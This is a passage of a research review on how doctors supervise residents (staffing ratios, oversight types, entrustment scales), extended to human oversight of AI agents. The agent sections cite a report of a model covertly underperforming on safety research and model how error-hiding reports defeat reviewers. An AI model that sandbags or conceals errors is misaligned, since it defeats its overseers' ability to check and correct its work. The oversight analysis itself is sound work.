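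If that explanation is correct, the attending's choice of when to scrub also protects patients, and a hospital could lose that protection by replacing her judgment with a rule. For example, if it had every fifth-year resident operate without a scrubbed attending, the reassuring results from operations that attendings had chosen to leave to residents would not apply to the operations they had chosen to scrub for.

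However, the database leaves out things that attendings notice. An attending may stay back because she has watched this resident do the operation well six times, which makes unscrubbed operations look safer than they would be with an average resident. Kashner and colleagues count an attending as scrubbed if she scrubbed at any point, so if she steps in because the patient is bleeding, the bad outcome counts against scrubbed operations. That could help explain why the odds of death in urology were 26% higher with a scrubbed attending, while the results in chest surgery strongly favored scrubbing. Kashner and colleagues tested for leftover bias and found none, but they caution that such tests can detect bias without being able to rule it out.

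Hip fractures in Britain show how large this bias can be. Goh, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*, followed 24,523 patients for four months after surgery. Residents performed 11,365 of the operations, 3,056 of them with no consultant in the operating room. Unsupervised residents' patients had acute kidney injury at 0.42 times the rate of supervised residents' patients, heart attacks at 0.55 times the rate and repeat operations at 0.61 times the rate. Death rates were about equal.

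It is much more likely that consultants stayed for the frailest patients than that their presence caused more than half of the kidney injuries. Before surgery, 9.3% of the supervised group had kidney failure, compared with 6.1% of the unsupervised group. Goh and colleagues adjusted for patients' illnesses and the gap in kidney injuries remained, so their data must have missed part of what the surgeons saw. They also attribute the results to selection, and conclude only that residents can safely operate alone on suitable cases.

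Heart surgeons divide their cases in a similar way. *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes of “Truly Autonomous” Senior Resident-Led with Consultant-Led Cardiac Surgery*, a ten-year study at one institution, found that consultants did significantly more of the combined and aortic operations, while residents without direct supervision did more of the simple bypasses.

### New residents in July

US residents start work or move up a year in July, regardless of which patients are ill. For patients admitted then, the resident's experience depends on the date rather than on an attending matching the case to the resident's ability. A rise in errors or deaths at this time is called the July effect.

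*Is the “July Effect” Real?* reports on incidents at a children's hospital with 282 active trainees. Reviewers identified 48 trainee errors in the July reports, or 5.49 per 1,000 trainee-days, compared with 3.43 in May and 3.55 in June. Among pediatric residents, the July rate was nearly twice the May or June rate. The hospital filed fewer incident reports overall in July (413) than in June (536), so a general surge in reporting does not explain the increase.

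But the rate was just as high in September, at 5.56, which is hard to reconcile with residents steadily improving after July. With fewer than 50 errors a month, some of the variation could be chance. The denominator is also crude, because it appears to be the number of trainees multiplied by the days in the month (282 × 31 = 8,742 for July), with no adjustment for how many trainees were on duty or how many patients they saw. And if attendings and nurses watch new residents more closely, they will report more errors even if the residents don't make more.

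Studies of the July effect are all hard to interpret because attendings may supervise more closely in July. The extra supervision could protect patients and so hide the danger of inexperience. If patients do worse, the cause could be inexperience, the simultaneous turnover of the whole team, or supervision that failed to make up for either. The Philadelphia trial gives more direct evidence about supervision. It found no measurable benefit from night intensivists, even in the months when residents were newest.

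Experience seems to matter in other comparisons. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* covers ten studies comparing residents in different years of training. In six, the patients of senior residents did better or were more satisfied. In another study, senior residents were involved in more complications, probably because they did the harder operations.

### Reviews of supervision and outcomes

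Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor (2017), in *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care*, collected 17 studies that compared more supervision with less or none. They separated what staff did from how patients fared:

| What the studies measured | Studies that found an improvement |
|---|---|
| Process of care, such as following guidelines | 12 of 14 |
| Patients' health | 3 of 6 |
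| Patients' experience of care | 0 of 3 |

Few of these studies resemble an attending checking a resident. Only four concerned doctors alone, and several others tested mentoring for nurses in African clinics. Just three were randomized trials, and eight compared the same staff before and after a change, so other improvements over the same period could have contributed to their results. The review left out deaths and complications, which the same team had covered in a 2016 review. That review linked supervision with fewer bad outcomes in high-risk invasive procedures such as surgery.

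The two largest studies of residents' process of care show a smaller version of the same pattern. In five emergency departments, direct supervision raised compliance with guidelines from 55% to 64% but did not make patients more satisfied. In a second study, supervised residents were more likely to follow the protocol for treating an injured spleen without surgery. A third study, from outpatient clinics in the 1970s, found no effect on care or patients' health.

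Researchers judged most of these processes from medical records, and an attending's presence may improve what residents write more than what they do. Observers of emergency residents could confirm only about half of the examinations the residents documented, so an apparent gain of nine percentage points in compliance may partly reflect better documentation. Studies of cardiopulmonary resuscitation avoid this problem because monitors recorded how fast and how deeply staff compressed the chest. The supervisor reviewed the recording with the team afterward, and later resuscitations improved. The supervisor was absent during the emergency but had an independent record of it, a combination that ward trials could not isolate.

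Snowdon and colleagues also describe a 2012 review by Farnan and colleagues, who concluded that supervising residents may improve their skills, their adherence to protocols and their patients' complication rates. According to Kashner and colleagues, Farnan's team warned that most of the studies were small, with weak designs and poor measures of supervision. Combining such studies makes the conclusion broader but not much firmer, because it doesn't remove the selection problem they share.

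### One anesthesiologist, several operating rooms

Even an excellent supervisor can have too many people to supervise. Medicare lets a physician direct up to four anesthetics at once. In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, Burns and colleagues (2022) analyzed 578,815 major operations at 23 US hospitals to test whether patients do worse as an anesthesiologist approaches that limit.

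Anesthesiologists sign in and out of each case, so the researchers could calculate the average number of operations the anesthesiologist was covering during each operation. For example, if the anesthesiologist covered two operations for the first three hours of a four-hour operation and four for the last hour, the average would be (3 × 2 + 1 × 4) / 4 = 2.5. The researchers then matched patients on patient, operation and hospital characteristics. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of major complication.

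| Operations covered at once | Patients who died or had a major complication | Odds compared with covering one to two |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% | (reference) |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) |

If the heavier workload caused the difference, having an anesthesiologist cover three to four operations instead of one to two would harm about one more patient in every 145. The added risk to each patient is small, but it would amount to many harmed patients across a country's hospitals. Medicare's payment rule changes above four operations, and all these anesthesiologists were within that limit, so staying within it does not mean that a heavier workload adds no risk.

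Selection could bias this result in either direction. A sensible scheduler gives the sickest patients to anesthesiologists with fewer other cases, which would make heavy workloads look safer than they are. If matching failed to remove that bias, the true effect is larger than the study found. But an anesthesiologist may be covering four rooms because the hospital is short-staffed that day, and tired nurses and rushed surgeons could cause the complications. The steady rise in complications from one group to the next fits a workload effect, but short staffing could also produce it. Kheterpal, one of the researchers, acknowledges in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that others need to replicate the finding.

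2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* explains that the study included rooms run by nurse anesthetists, nurses with specialist training in anesthesia, and excluded rooms with more than slight involvement by residents. Most of the people supervised were therefore not residents. A resident may need more help than an experienced nurse anesthetist, so the figures could understate the risk of supervising several residents at once.

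Medicare also allows surgeons to overlap operations under certain conditions, and the effect of this was less uniform. *Association of overlapping surgery with perioperative outcomes* (2019) found no significant overall difference in deaths or complications. But among high-risk patients, 5.8% died when their operation overlapped with another, compared with 4.7% when it did not. Dividing a supervisor's attention may do little harm in routine cases and much more in difficult ones. If so, an average over all patients would hide most of the danger.

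An older Dutch study supports the idea that having a supervisor within reach matters. *Impact of anesthesia management characteristics* compared 807 patients who died or remained in a coma within a day of anesthesia with 883 who did not, from a population of 869,483. The odds of death or coma were about half as high when an anesthesiologist was directly available (odds ratio 0.46). They were also lower with several other signs of an orderly department, including checking equipment with a protocol and checklist (0.64) and documenting the check (0.61). Documenting a check can't save anyone by itself, but careful teams probably do all these things, so some of the apparent benefit of an available anesthesiologist may come from the team's carefulness in general.

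### One person supervising many agents

The anesthesia results support a limit on how many cases one person covers at once, even when a trained professional is looking after each one. They give no number for AI agents. A simple model shows why the number doesn't transfer. Suppose each case needs the supervisor's attention for a share q of the time, independently of the others. When one of n cases needs her, the probability that at least one of the others needs her too is

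1 − (1 − q)^(n − 1).

| Cases at once | Each needs her 5% of the time | Each needs her 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 62% | 9% |

By this measure, twenty agents that seldom need help would be easier to cover than four demanding patients. Delay also does less harm if an agent, unlike a patient under anesthesia, can stop and wait, because the programmer loses only time.

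Other differences favor a lower limit. The nurse anesthetist stays with the patient, recognizes most trouble and calls for help, whereas an agent that has misunderstood its task may carry on without asking anyone. Agents built on the same model may also go wrong together, so the assumption of independence could fail just when the supervisor is busiest. The workload model also counts only requests for help, not time spent checking output. If checking an agent's output properly takes 12 minutes for every hour it works, one person can check five agents with no breaks. With a sixth, some work must wait or go through without a proper check.

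Companies could use the anesthesia researchers' measure to look for their own limit on how many agents one person can oversee, since session logs record when each agent was running and who was responsible for it. Comparing busy reviewers with less busy ones would repeat the problem of the scrubbed attendings, because people probably run more agents at once when the tasks are easy. Assigning the number of agents at random would avoid that problem. Reporting results separately for risky tasks would keep routine tasks from hiding any harm.

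## Interviews and surveys: how supervisors decide what to check

An attending in charge of several residents can't repeat all their work, so she must choose which parts to check. Databases of operations and claims may show how those choices turned out, but not why she made them. To learn the reasons, researchers have watched teaching teams at work and asked doctors when they step in.

### Four kinds of oversight

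*Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2008) draws partly on 216 hours of observing 88 members of internal medicine and emergency teams in Canada, and on brief interviews with 65 of them. The participants knew that someone was observing them but not that the study was about supervision. A year earlier, the group had used this fieldwork to describe four kinds of oversight.

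In **routine oversight**, the supervisor plans the checks in advance. On daily rounds, for example, a resident presents each patient and the attending asks questions to make sure nothing is wrong. The attending then usually confirms or adjusts the resident's plan.

**Responsive oversight** is extra checking prompted by something worrying. One team wanted to send home a man with severe lung disease because he was up and about and going outside to smoke. But his chart looked terrible, particularly his blood gases, which show how well the lungs are working. The attending couldn't reconcile the chart with how the man was acting, so he went back, watched him, talked to him and carefully repeated the examination.

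In **direct patient care**, the supervisor takes over because the situation is beyond the trainee's ability. While one team was examining a woman with lung cancer and an irregular heartbeat, her heart rate shot up. The attending talked briefly with the senior resident, then fetched a drug to slow her heart and injected it, without discussing the plan with the junior resident responsible for her.

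**Backstage oversight** is checking done without the trainee's knowledge. One attending looked up every blood result to make sure the residents hadn't missed anything. Others examined patients while the residents were at home after a night on call.

Routine oversight depends heavily on what the resident says. In responsive oversight, the attending checks for herself, but only after something has made her suspicious, such as a very sick patient, an alarmed nurse or a story that doesn't fit the chart. A false but consistent account from the resident may never prompt that check. A backstage check doesn't depend on such a prompt, and the resident can't prepare for it. It may also leave no trace in the signed note, so a study of countersignatures could miss some of the best supervision in a hospital.

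Supervisors also checked more when they doubted a particular trainee. One attending trusted a resident's physical examinations so little that she or he constantly repeated them or went in to watch. Trust therefore affects how much a supervisor checks even when nothing looks wrong.

*The do's, don't and don't knows of supporting transition* criticizes the fieldwork for leaving out patients and relying on professionals' assumptions about them. The omission matters when a resident invents findings, because the patient may be the only other person who knows that the resident never examined their chest.

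### What makes a resident trustworthy

Kennedy and colleagues found that supervisors considered four things when judging whether a trainee could work independently: knowledge and skill, awareness of limits, truthfulness, and conscientiousness. The resident with the pneumonia patient shows knowledge by choosing a suitable antibiotic, and awareness of his limits by calling when her breathing gets worse and he doesn't know why. He is truthful if he reports only the chest sounds he heard, and conscientious if he goes back at midnight to check her oxygen as he promised.

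A written examination tests only a resident's knowledge. Knowledge can even make dishonesty harder to detect, because a resident who knows what a normal chest examination sounds like can invent convincing findings.

Ten Cate (2016), in *Entrustment as Assessment*, gives a list very similar to Kennedy's: ability, humility, integrity and reliability. He recommends that training programs judge all four before they reduce supervision. He draws partly on Kennedy's study, so the resemblance is not independent confirmation.

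In *How Do Supervising Physicians Decide to Entrust Residents With Unsupervised Tasks?* (2014), Choo, Arora and colleagues looked more broadly at why supervisors hand over tasks. They reanalyzed 2006 interviews with 90 attendings and residents at the University of Chicago and found 535 mentions of trust. They sorted these using a framework from a 2010 study by Sterkenburg and colleagues, in which anesthesiologists gave residents more or less autonomy depending on factors such as trustworthiness, medical knowledge and level of training.

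| What the mention concerned | Mentions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The resident | 170 | Whether he knows his limits |
| The task and its setting | 146 | How complicated the case is |
| The supervisor | 120 | Whether she is experienced enough to let go |
| The wider system | 99 | How many patients the resident has |

About two thirds of the mentions concerned something other than the resident. An attending may leave his work unchecked because the case is simple, or because she is confident she could correct a mistake. So we can't conclude that she thinks highly of him just because she didn't check.

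Among the resident's qualities, medical knowledge came up 39 times, accountability 18, recognition of limitations 16 and honesty 13. Confidence or overconfidence came up 29 times. Attendings used residents' apparent confidence to judge their ability, though some treated overconfidence as a warning. One resident thought that people assumed competence from a confident personality and presenting style, and said "they just let me run with it".

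These counts show what came up in conversation, which may not be what mattered most. Attendings may seldom mention honesty because they take it for granted until a resident lies to them.

### Testing the account

An attending gets much of her evidence about a resident from the way he presents cases. *Questioning Competence* (2007) analyzes recordings of 26 case presentations in emergency medicine and distinguishes three types of question. With the pneumonia patient, the attending might ask how long the fever has lasted to clarify the case, why the resident chose this antibiotic to probe his understanding, or how he knows the patient doesn't have a blood clot in the lung to challenge an assumption. The study found that attendings used the probing and challenging questions to assess competence.

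Such questions test how the resident reasons from the facts he supplied, so he can answer all of them well even if he made up the finding that the patient's lungs are clear.

Kennedy and colleagues also found that supervisors used trainees' language to judge whether to trust them. *It sounds like a good handover but can I trust it* warns that a doctor handing a patient over to another doctor may sound confident and follow the accepted format while giving wrong information. In the workplace, the listener can check accuracy only by assessing the patient afterward. The paper notes a lack of workplace studies on whether handovers that sound good are accurate.

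*Comparing resident-patient encounters and case presentations in a family medicine clinic* found that residents' presentations largely matched what had happened during the visit but consistently left out the patient's social history and point of view. The presentations also contained hints of problems in how residents had communicated with patients, but supervisors rarely followed up on them.

A spot check is a better test of truthfulness. Several attendings told Choo and colleagues that they used a "litmus test" early in a resident's rotation. They looked up laboratory results before rounds, then waited to see whether the resident knew them. One attending gave the example of a two-gram drop in hemoglobin, which can mean that a patient is bleeding. A resident who doesn't mention the drop may not have looked, but if he reports a normal value, the attending knows that the report is false.

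Spot checks are good at exposing habits but often miss rare lapses. A resident who misreports one value in 20 would pass ten random spot checks about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Many attendings also relied on their early impressions for the rest of the rotation, so a resident who did well in the first few days might face fewer checks for weeks.

Attendings can also compare a trainee's account with other people's. In *Insight in the development of the mutual trust relationship*, a trainer of family doctors based trust partly on whether trainees discussed past cases openly, and was wary when a trainee told only success stories while the practice assistant and patients had their own reports. This comparison uses patients' accounts as evidence and takes the trainer less time than repeating the consultation.

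### Why residents don't call

A resident under indirect supervision may recognize trouble and still not call the attending. *Preserving professional credibility* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2009) extended the Canadian fieldwork with 36 long interviews, using videotaped scenarios to bring out influences that trainees might not mention unprompted. When deciding whether to ask for help, trainees considered how important the question was and how approachable the supervisor seemed, but also their own wish for independence and the fact that the supervisor would evaluate them. They believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility.

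To protect it, trainees made a plan before asking, built a case for the question's importance, chose carefully whom to ask, and saved questions for a good moment. Making a plan first is probably good training, but saving a question is riskier because a patient who is short of breath at night can get much worse before a convenient moment arrives. One Chicago resident said that after 11 p.m. the threshold for calling went up and "the patient has to be sicker". The danger to the patient is the same at any hour, so by this resident's account, a sleeping attending hears about fewer of the problems she would want to know about.

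*'It's a Cultural Expectation...'* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2009) attributes the pressure on trainees to manage alone to their desire to be seen as real doctors, heavy workloads and constant evaluation. A resident who is unsure has to admit it to someone who may be grading him.

His fear of losing credibility has some basis. In *Factors influencing novice supervisors' trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training*, a new supervisor began to doubt a fourth-year resident who had asked a question the supervisor expected from a second-year. Yet a Chicago attending said of residents who never checked in, "I don't trust your judgment". The two attitudes are compatible, since a supervisor may want residents to call about hard problems and not about easy ones, but the residents who most need to call are those who can't tell which kind they are facing.

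Supervisors may discourage questions without meaning to. The Australian family medicine trainees in *With a grain of salt?* reported almost no open discouragement, apart from one mention of audible sighs on the telephone. When supervisors told them to trust their own judgment, some took it as encouragement and others as "pushback". According to *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, supervisors who leave nearly everything to trainees can make them feel overwhelmed and afraid that nobody will recognize their limitations. Such a supervisor may get few calls and wrongly conclude that the trainees are competent.

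None of these interviews shows how often residents fail to call when they should. The three Kennedy papers also draw on the same observations, so they should count as one body of evidence, not as three studies that agree.

### What residents said they would lie about

Even a resident who does call may not tell the truth. *Lying to each other* (Green, Farber and colleagues, 2000) reports a confidential survey sent in 1998 to all 330 internal medicine residents at four teaching hospitals, of whom 67% replied. The residents read short invented scenarios and said how likely they would be to deceive a colleague.

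| Deception in the scenario | Residents likely to use it |
|---|---|
| Deceive a colleague to avoid swapping on-call duty | 36% |
| Misstate a diagnosis in the record to protect a patient's privacy | 15% |
| Make up a laboratory value when talking to an attending | 14% |
| Substitute their own urine in a drug test to protect a colleague | 6% |
| Lie about having checked a patient's stool for blood, to hide a mistake | 5% |

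The 14% of residents who would make up a laboratory value (about 31 of the roughly 221 who replied) matter most for sign-off, because the attending would be approving care based on a number nobody had measured. If each of an attending's four residents independently had a 14% chance of doing this in the situation described, the chance that at least one would do it is 45% (1 − 0.86⁴).

But residents were answering questions about hypothetical cases, so their answers don't show how often they actually lied. They may have understated their willingness to lie, even in a confidential survey, and the third who didn't reply may have been less honest or just busier. Some may have overstated it, because a hypothetical lie has no consequences. In some scenarios, small changes to the story altered the answers, so the percentages partly reflect the situations the researchers chose. Motives also differed,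 and misstating a diagnosis to protect privacy illustrates the conflict between truth-telling and a patient's good that Everett and colleagues (2011) describe.

The survey is also old. Record systems now import laboratory results automatically, so an attending who checks can quickly spot an invented value. But a bedside stool test may leave no evidence except the resident's word. The 5% figure, though smaller, is more worrying than it seems because an attending has little hope of catching that lie later.

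Some trainees give false accounts without deliberately lying. *On Bullsh\*t and Medical Education* describes trainees who consistently claim far more experience than their peers and then can't show the ability to match. On this view, most are inflating their self-image with little regard for whether the claim is true. Whether they are lying matters for discipline, but the patient is affected either way because the attending supervises less closely than she should. The observers who followed emergency residents provide better evidence than any survey does of how far accounts depart from the work, though they couldn't tell how many residents meant to deceive.

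### The same four grounds for an AI agent

Knowledge and skill are the easiest of the four to test in an agent, because a company can run it on tasks with known answers. Reviewers should be wary of judging an agent's skill by its language, the way attendings judge a trainee's, because an agent can clearly and confidently explain code that doesn't work.

Awareness of limits is harder to judge, because an agent's questions may not reflect uncertainty. A coding agent that asks for approval before every command does so because of a software setting, so the user can't tell from its requests which commands are doubtful. A resident's call at midnight is informative because he doesn't call about everything. To test whether an agent recognizes its limits, a company could give it some tasks with complete instructions and others with an essential requirement missing, and compare how often it asks questions.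 An agent that recognizes its limits should ask more often when a requirement is missing.

An agent has no career to protect, but its training could make it similarly reluctant to ask questions. If developers reward it only for finishing tasks, it may score better by making a guess that usually works than by asking.

On truthfulness, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that one of the company's models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A reviewer who checks the work only when the agent's summary contains a worrying sign would not check it in a case like that.

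Reviewers of agents can check conscientiousness more easily than attendings can. Software can log whether an agent ran every test it lists, without relying on the agent's report, while attendings have no comparable log of whether a resident listened to a patient's chest. Reading the agent's log is a form of backstage oversight.

### What clinicians expect to check

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The interviewer first explained what an agent is. The clinicians then discussed the AI tools they used and what they expected from agents that could, for example, arrange referrals or organize a discharge.

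They expected to remain responsible for whatever the agent did. They were more willing to delegate scheduling and documentation than decisions that involve risk or clinical judgment. Many doubted the agent would save them much effort, since they would have to check its work. One physician thought the work would be different but not really less, and a nurse said they would still want to check what the system had entered even if documentation were automatic.

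Another nurse predicted how that checking might fade: "people stop questioning the system because it usually works". This is the same pattern as the attending's early litmus test. A long run of good work is a reason to check less, but a reviewer who stops checking altogether cannot notice when the work gets worse.

One physician could not trust an agent in clinical care without understanding why it acted. But if the agent writes the explanation, that explanation also needs to be verified. The clinicians also demanded actions they could trace and audit afterward, which would give them evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

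The participants were volunteers, and most of their comments about agents were expectations. The interviews are good evidence of what clinicians think they should check, but a nurse who intends to read every entry may not manage it at the end of a long shift.

### Sign-off that rests on the worker's account

A reviewer who works only from an account can't catch an error that the account conceals. Let h be the share of errors that the worker's account reveals, and r the share of those that the reviewer notices. Suppose that she also examines a randomly chosen share s of the work independently and finds every error there. Her catch rate is then

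d = s + (1 − s)·h·r.

| Errors the account reveals (h) | Revealed errors she notices (r) | Work she examines independently (s) | Catch rate (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 56% |
| 80% | 90% | 0% | 72% |
| 0% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

If the supervisor doesn't look at the work independently, her catch rate can't exceed h, even with perfect attention. Her sign-off is therefore limited by how honest and complete the resident's or agent's account is. The less the account reveals, the more random checks help. If she examines only the work whose account worries her, as in responsive oversight, she will miss the errors that are least apparent from the account.

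Interviews can't supply any of these numbers, because attendings don't know about errors they never discovered and residents can't describe questions they didn't know to ask. Estimating h requires comparing workers' reports with their actions, as the emergency department observers did.

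## Entrustment frameworks and whether they carry over to agents

Attendings often don't record how much they trust a resident, so the next attending has to start again. Medical educators have tried to replace some of this private judgment with explicit entrustment decisions, which let a particular trainee do a particular task at a stated level of supervision. Several groups now want to give AI systems more autonomy in a similar way. Whether that is safe depends on how well entrustment works for trainees and whether the reasons it works also apply to agents.

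### Work that a supervisor can hand over whole

An **entrustable professional activity** is a unit of professional work that a supervisor can hand over completely once a trainee has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. Ten Cate, Chen and colleagues (2015) use this definition in *Curriculum development for the workplace using Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* and contrast activities with competencies, which are qualities of a person. Taking a patient's history, for example, is an activity that requires medical knowledge and communication skill, so a supervisor can judge both by watching one piece of work.

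Many important parts of a doctor's job don't meet the definition. "Demonstrating professional behaviour" fails because no supervisor could name the day a trainee may start doing it. "Recognising child abuse" fails because it can't be separated from examining children, and "Care for acute or new patients" is too broad to judge in one decision. By the same tests, an AI agent could be entrusted with "refunding undelivered orders under $50", but not with "being careful with customer data", which is a condition on all its work, or "looking after the website", which covers dozens of jobs with different risks.

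Ten Cate and colleagues describe one activity in full, a routine check-up by a medical student in Utrecht. The student measures heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen level, explains each step to the patient, and reports and interprets the results for the team. The activity covers only adults whose circulation is stable. Before doing it without a supervisor in the room, the student must have taken each measurement at least five times, done each satisfactorily at least twice in front of an experienced professional, and discussed one case with a qualified professional. The permission lapses after a year without practice.

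The same check-up looks like this at each of ten Cate's five levels:

| Level | What the trainee may do | The routine check-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be present and observe | The student watches a nurse take the readings |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor in the room | The student takes the readings while the nurse stands by |
| 3 | Act with a supervisor available on request | The student sees the patient alone and can call the nurse |
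| 4 | Act with only distant supervision | The student works with nobody close at hand, and someone may look over the readings later |
| 5 | Supervise junior trainees | The student oversees a newer student's check-ups |

Levels 2 to 4 correspond to the ACGME's direct supervision, indirect supervision and oversight. Level 3 covers very different amounts of checking, and a version of the scale for medical students divides it into three. In the strictest form, the supervisor double-checks every finding, and in the next, only the key ones. In the loosest, she is available by phone and reviews what the student found. We therefore can't tell from the level alone whether anyone checks the findings independently.

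### Permission for today and standing permission

An attending might let a resident drain fluid from a patient's chest this afternoon because the case is easy and a colleague is nearby. Her permission doesn't extend to doing it alone at night next month. Ten Cate and colleagues call this an ad hoc decision and contrast it with a summative decision, which gives lasting permission, as a driver's license does. They accept that ad hoc decisions often come from gut feeling, but they want summative decisions to rest on systematic observation and information from several sources, and they strongly recommend that more than one staff member sign. They also advise against making many more than ten summative decisions per trainee per year, so that each one remains a significant step.

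People who use AI agents make both kinds of decision. A programmer who approves one command makes an ad hoc decision. If she tells the software to stop asking about commands of that kind, she gives it standing permission, possibly with a single click and based on the last few commands.

Rating scales also differ in whether they cover past help or future supervision. *“Languaging” tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment* describes retrospective scales, which record how much help the attending gave on one occasion. The Zwisch scale, used in surgery, has four levels: "show and tell", "active help", "passive help" and "supervision only". The five-point Ottawa scale runs from "I had to do" to "I did not need to be there". On a prospective scale, the rater instead judges how much supervision the trainee should have next time.

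The answers can differ for good reasons. A resident who removed a straightforward gallbladder without help has earned the top Ottawa score, but the attending may still want to be in the room when the resident operates on a badly inflamed one. A record of little help can also reflect an inattentive attending rather than a good resident. To learn about situations the record doesn't cover, ten Cate and colleagues recommend asking the trainee after a case what he would have done if the patient had shown some other sign.

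### How much a rating depends on the rater

Taiwan's ear, nose and throat specialists rate residents on a national five-level scale much like ten Cate's. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, analyzed 45,526 of these ratings, which 448 attendings had given to 466 residents, and estimated where the variation came from:

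| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between residents | 26.9% |
| Some attendings rate everyone higher than others do | 10.8% |
| Particular attendings rate particular residents higher or lower | 10.4% |
| The activity, the setting and related combinations | 11.8% |
| The particular encounter, and anything unexplained | 40.1% |

Only about a quarter of the variation in single ratings reflects the resident. Averaging helps because the other influences partly cancel out. The researchers measure how far with a dependability coefficient:

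dependability = resident variation / (resident variation + remaining error).

The reliability of one rating is 26.9/100, or 0.27. Ten ratings from three attendings raise it to 0.65, and 30 ratings from six attendings, covering six activities and four settings, raise it to 0.80. With ten ratings, the standard error is still 0.42 points. A resident's average of 3.6 is therefore compatible with a true value from about 2.8 to 4.4, and the program can't tell whether the resident needs a supervisor within call.

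The number of raters matters as much as the number of ratings. If one attending gave all 30 ratings, the same calculation yields a dependability of about 0.52. More ratings from her could not raise it above 26.9/(26.9 + 10.8 + 10.4), or 0.56, because her general leniency and her opinion of this resident would never average out. A person who has happily used one agent for months may face a similar limit, because all of that person's approvals reflect one reviewer's standard, however lenient.

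The Taiwanese figures probably make the ratings look better than they are, because the residents ranged from beginners to those about to finish. Some of the difference between their ratings reflects seniority, which a program already knows. No two attendings independently rated the same encounter, so the study can't show how often two attendings would agree about the same performance.

Supervisors can disagree widely about the same skill. Harrison, Nobleza and colleagues (2026), in *Entrustment and Simulated Performance of Neurocritical Care Advanced Practice Providers*, studied 28 nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for patients with severe brain injuries and similar emergencies. Supervising physicians gave them a median rating of 3 out of 5 for managing a patient's airway, while supervisors who were themselves nurse practitioners or physician assistants gave a median of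 5. The second group rated only 17 of the 28, but the two-level gap separates someone who needs close backup from someone fit to teach others.

### Whether ratings predict later work

Harrison and colleagues then filmed each participant managing two simulated emergencies and scored the recordings against a checklist of 43 actions. Physicians' entrustment ratings correlated fairly well with these scores (0.57, where 1 is a perfect match), while the other supervisors' ratings showed almost no correlation (−0.02). But the second comparison included only 17 people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

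The result for physicians is also weaker than it looks. The study team members who scored the recordings had also given entrustment ratings, so their earlier opinions could have influenced the scores. Physicians' ratings tracked months of experience (0.85) more closely than performance, which suggests the physicians were partly rating seniority.

Larger studies can have a similar problem when they rely on a single rater's opinion. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* (Basehore, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found correlations of 0.43 to 0.75 between entrustment and clinical skill within rotations, across 4,217 evaluations of medical students. But supervisors recorded both judgments on the same form, so the correlations mainly show that each supervisor's two judgments were consistent with each other.

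To test prediction properly, researchers need results from after training, when the former resident works unsupervised. The best available evidence uses the ACGME's Milestones, ratings that US programs report twice a year. A 4 on the usual five-point scale means "ready for unsupervised practice", which is close to an entrustment decision but not the same thing.

Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, linked the ratings of 327 vascular surgeons six months before graduation to 4,213 operations that they later performed to repair weakened aortas. Among surgeons from programs with an average rating of 3.5, each extra point went with half the odds of a major complication. That link faded in programs with higher averages:

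| Program's average rating | Odds of a major complication for each extra point | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.95 |
| 3.75 | 0.68 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| 4.00 | 0.92 | 0.65 to 1.29 |
| 4.25 | 1.24 | 0.77 to 2.00 |

The average across programs was 3.97, so in a typical program the ratings did little to predict who would have complications. Smith and colleagues suggest that programs with low averages may resist grade inflation and use more of the scale. If so, ratings predict performance only in programs where supervisors are willing to give low ones.

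Trainees' ratings have a small but more consistent link with patients' later opinions of them. In *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025) followed 1,349 doctors into their first year of practice. Doctors with higher ratings for professionalism or communication received the best possible answer from patients 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more often. The same researchers describe conflicting results in general surgery. One study found no association between ratings and complications or deaths, while another, which used machine learning to search a larger set of ratings, found some associations.

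The ratings may still be useful even if they predict later performance only weakly. If programs retrain the residents who get low ratings, those residents may do well afterward because the ratings identified them. But the evidence gives little support for treating a trainee's score as a precise forecast, and anyone who borrows the method for AI should expect to have to show that it works there.

### Levels proposed for AI

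Medical educators made the first of these transfers within their own field. *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, including ten Cate, 2025) proposes an entrustment scale for AI tools that help train health professionals, for example by screening medical school applications. Educators would judge a tool's ability to do a given task accurately, its integrity (whether it is transparent and honest) and its benevolence (whether it fits ethical principles).

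In *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) build on that proposal with six levels, from no entrustment (level 0) to helping a committee identify learners who need support. They order the levels by how much harm an unreviewed error would do. Each level describes a kind of task and the oversight it requires, so a tool doesn't move up a level by performing well, as a resident does. Unreviewed decisions about admissions or grades stay at level 0 however capable the tool is.

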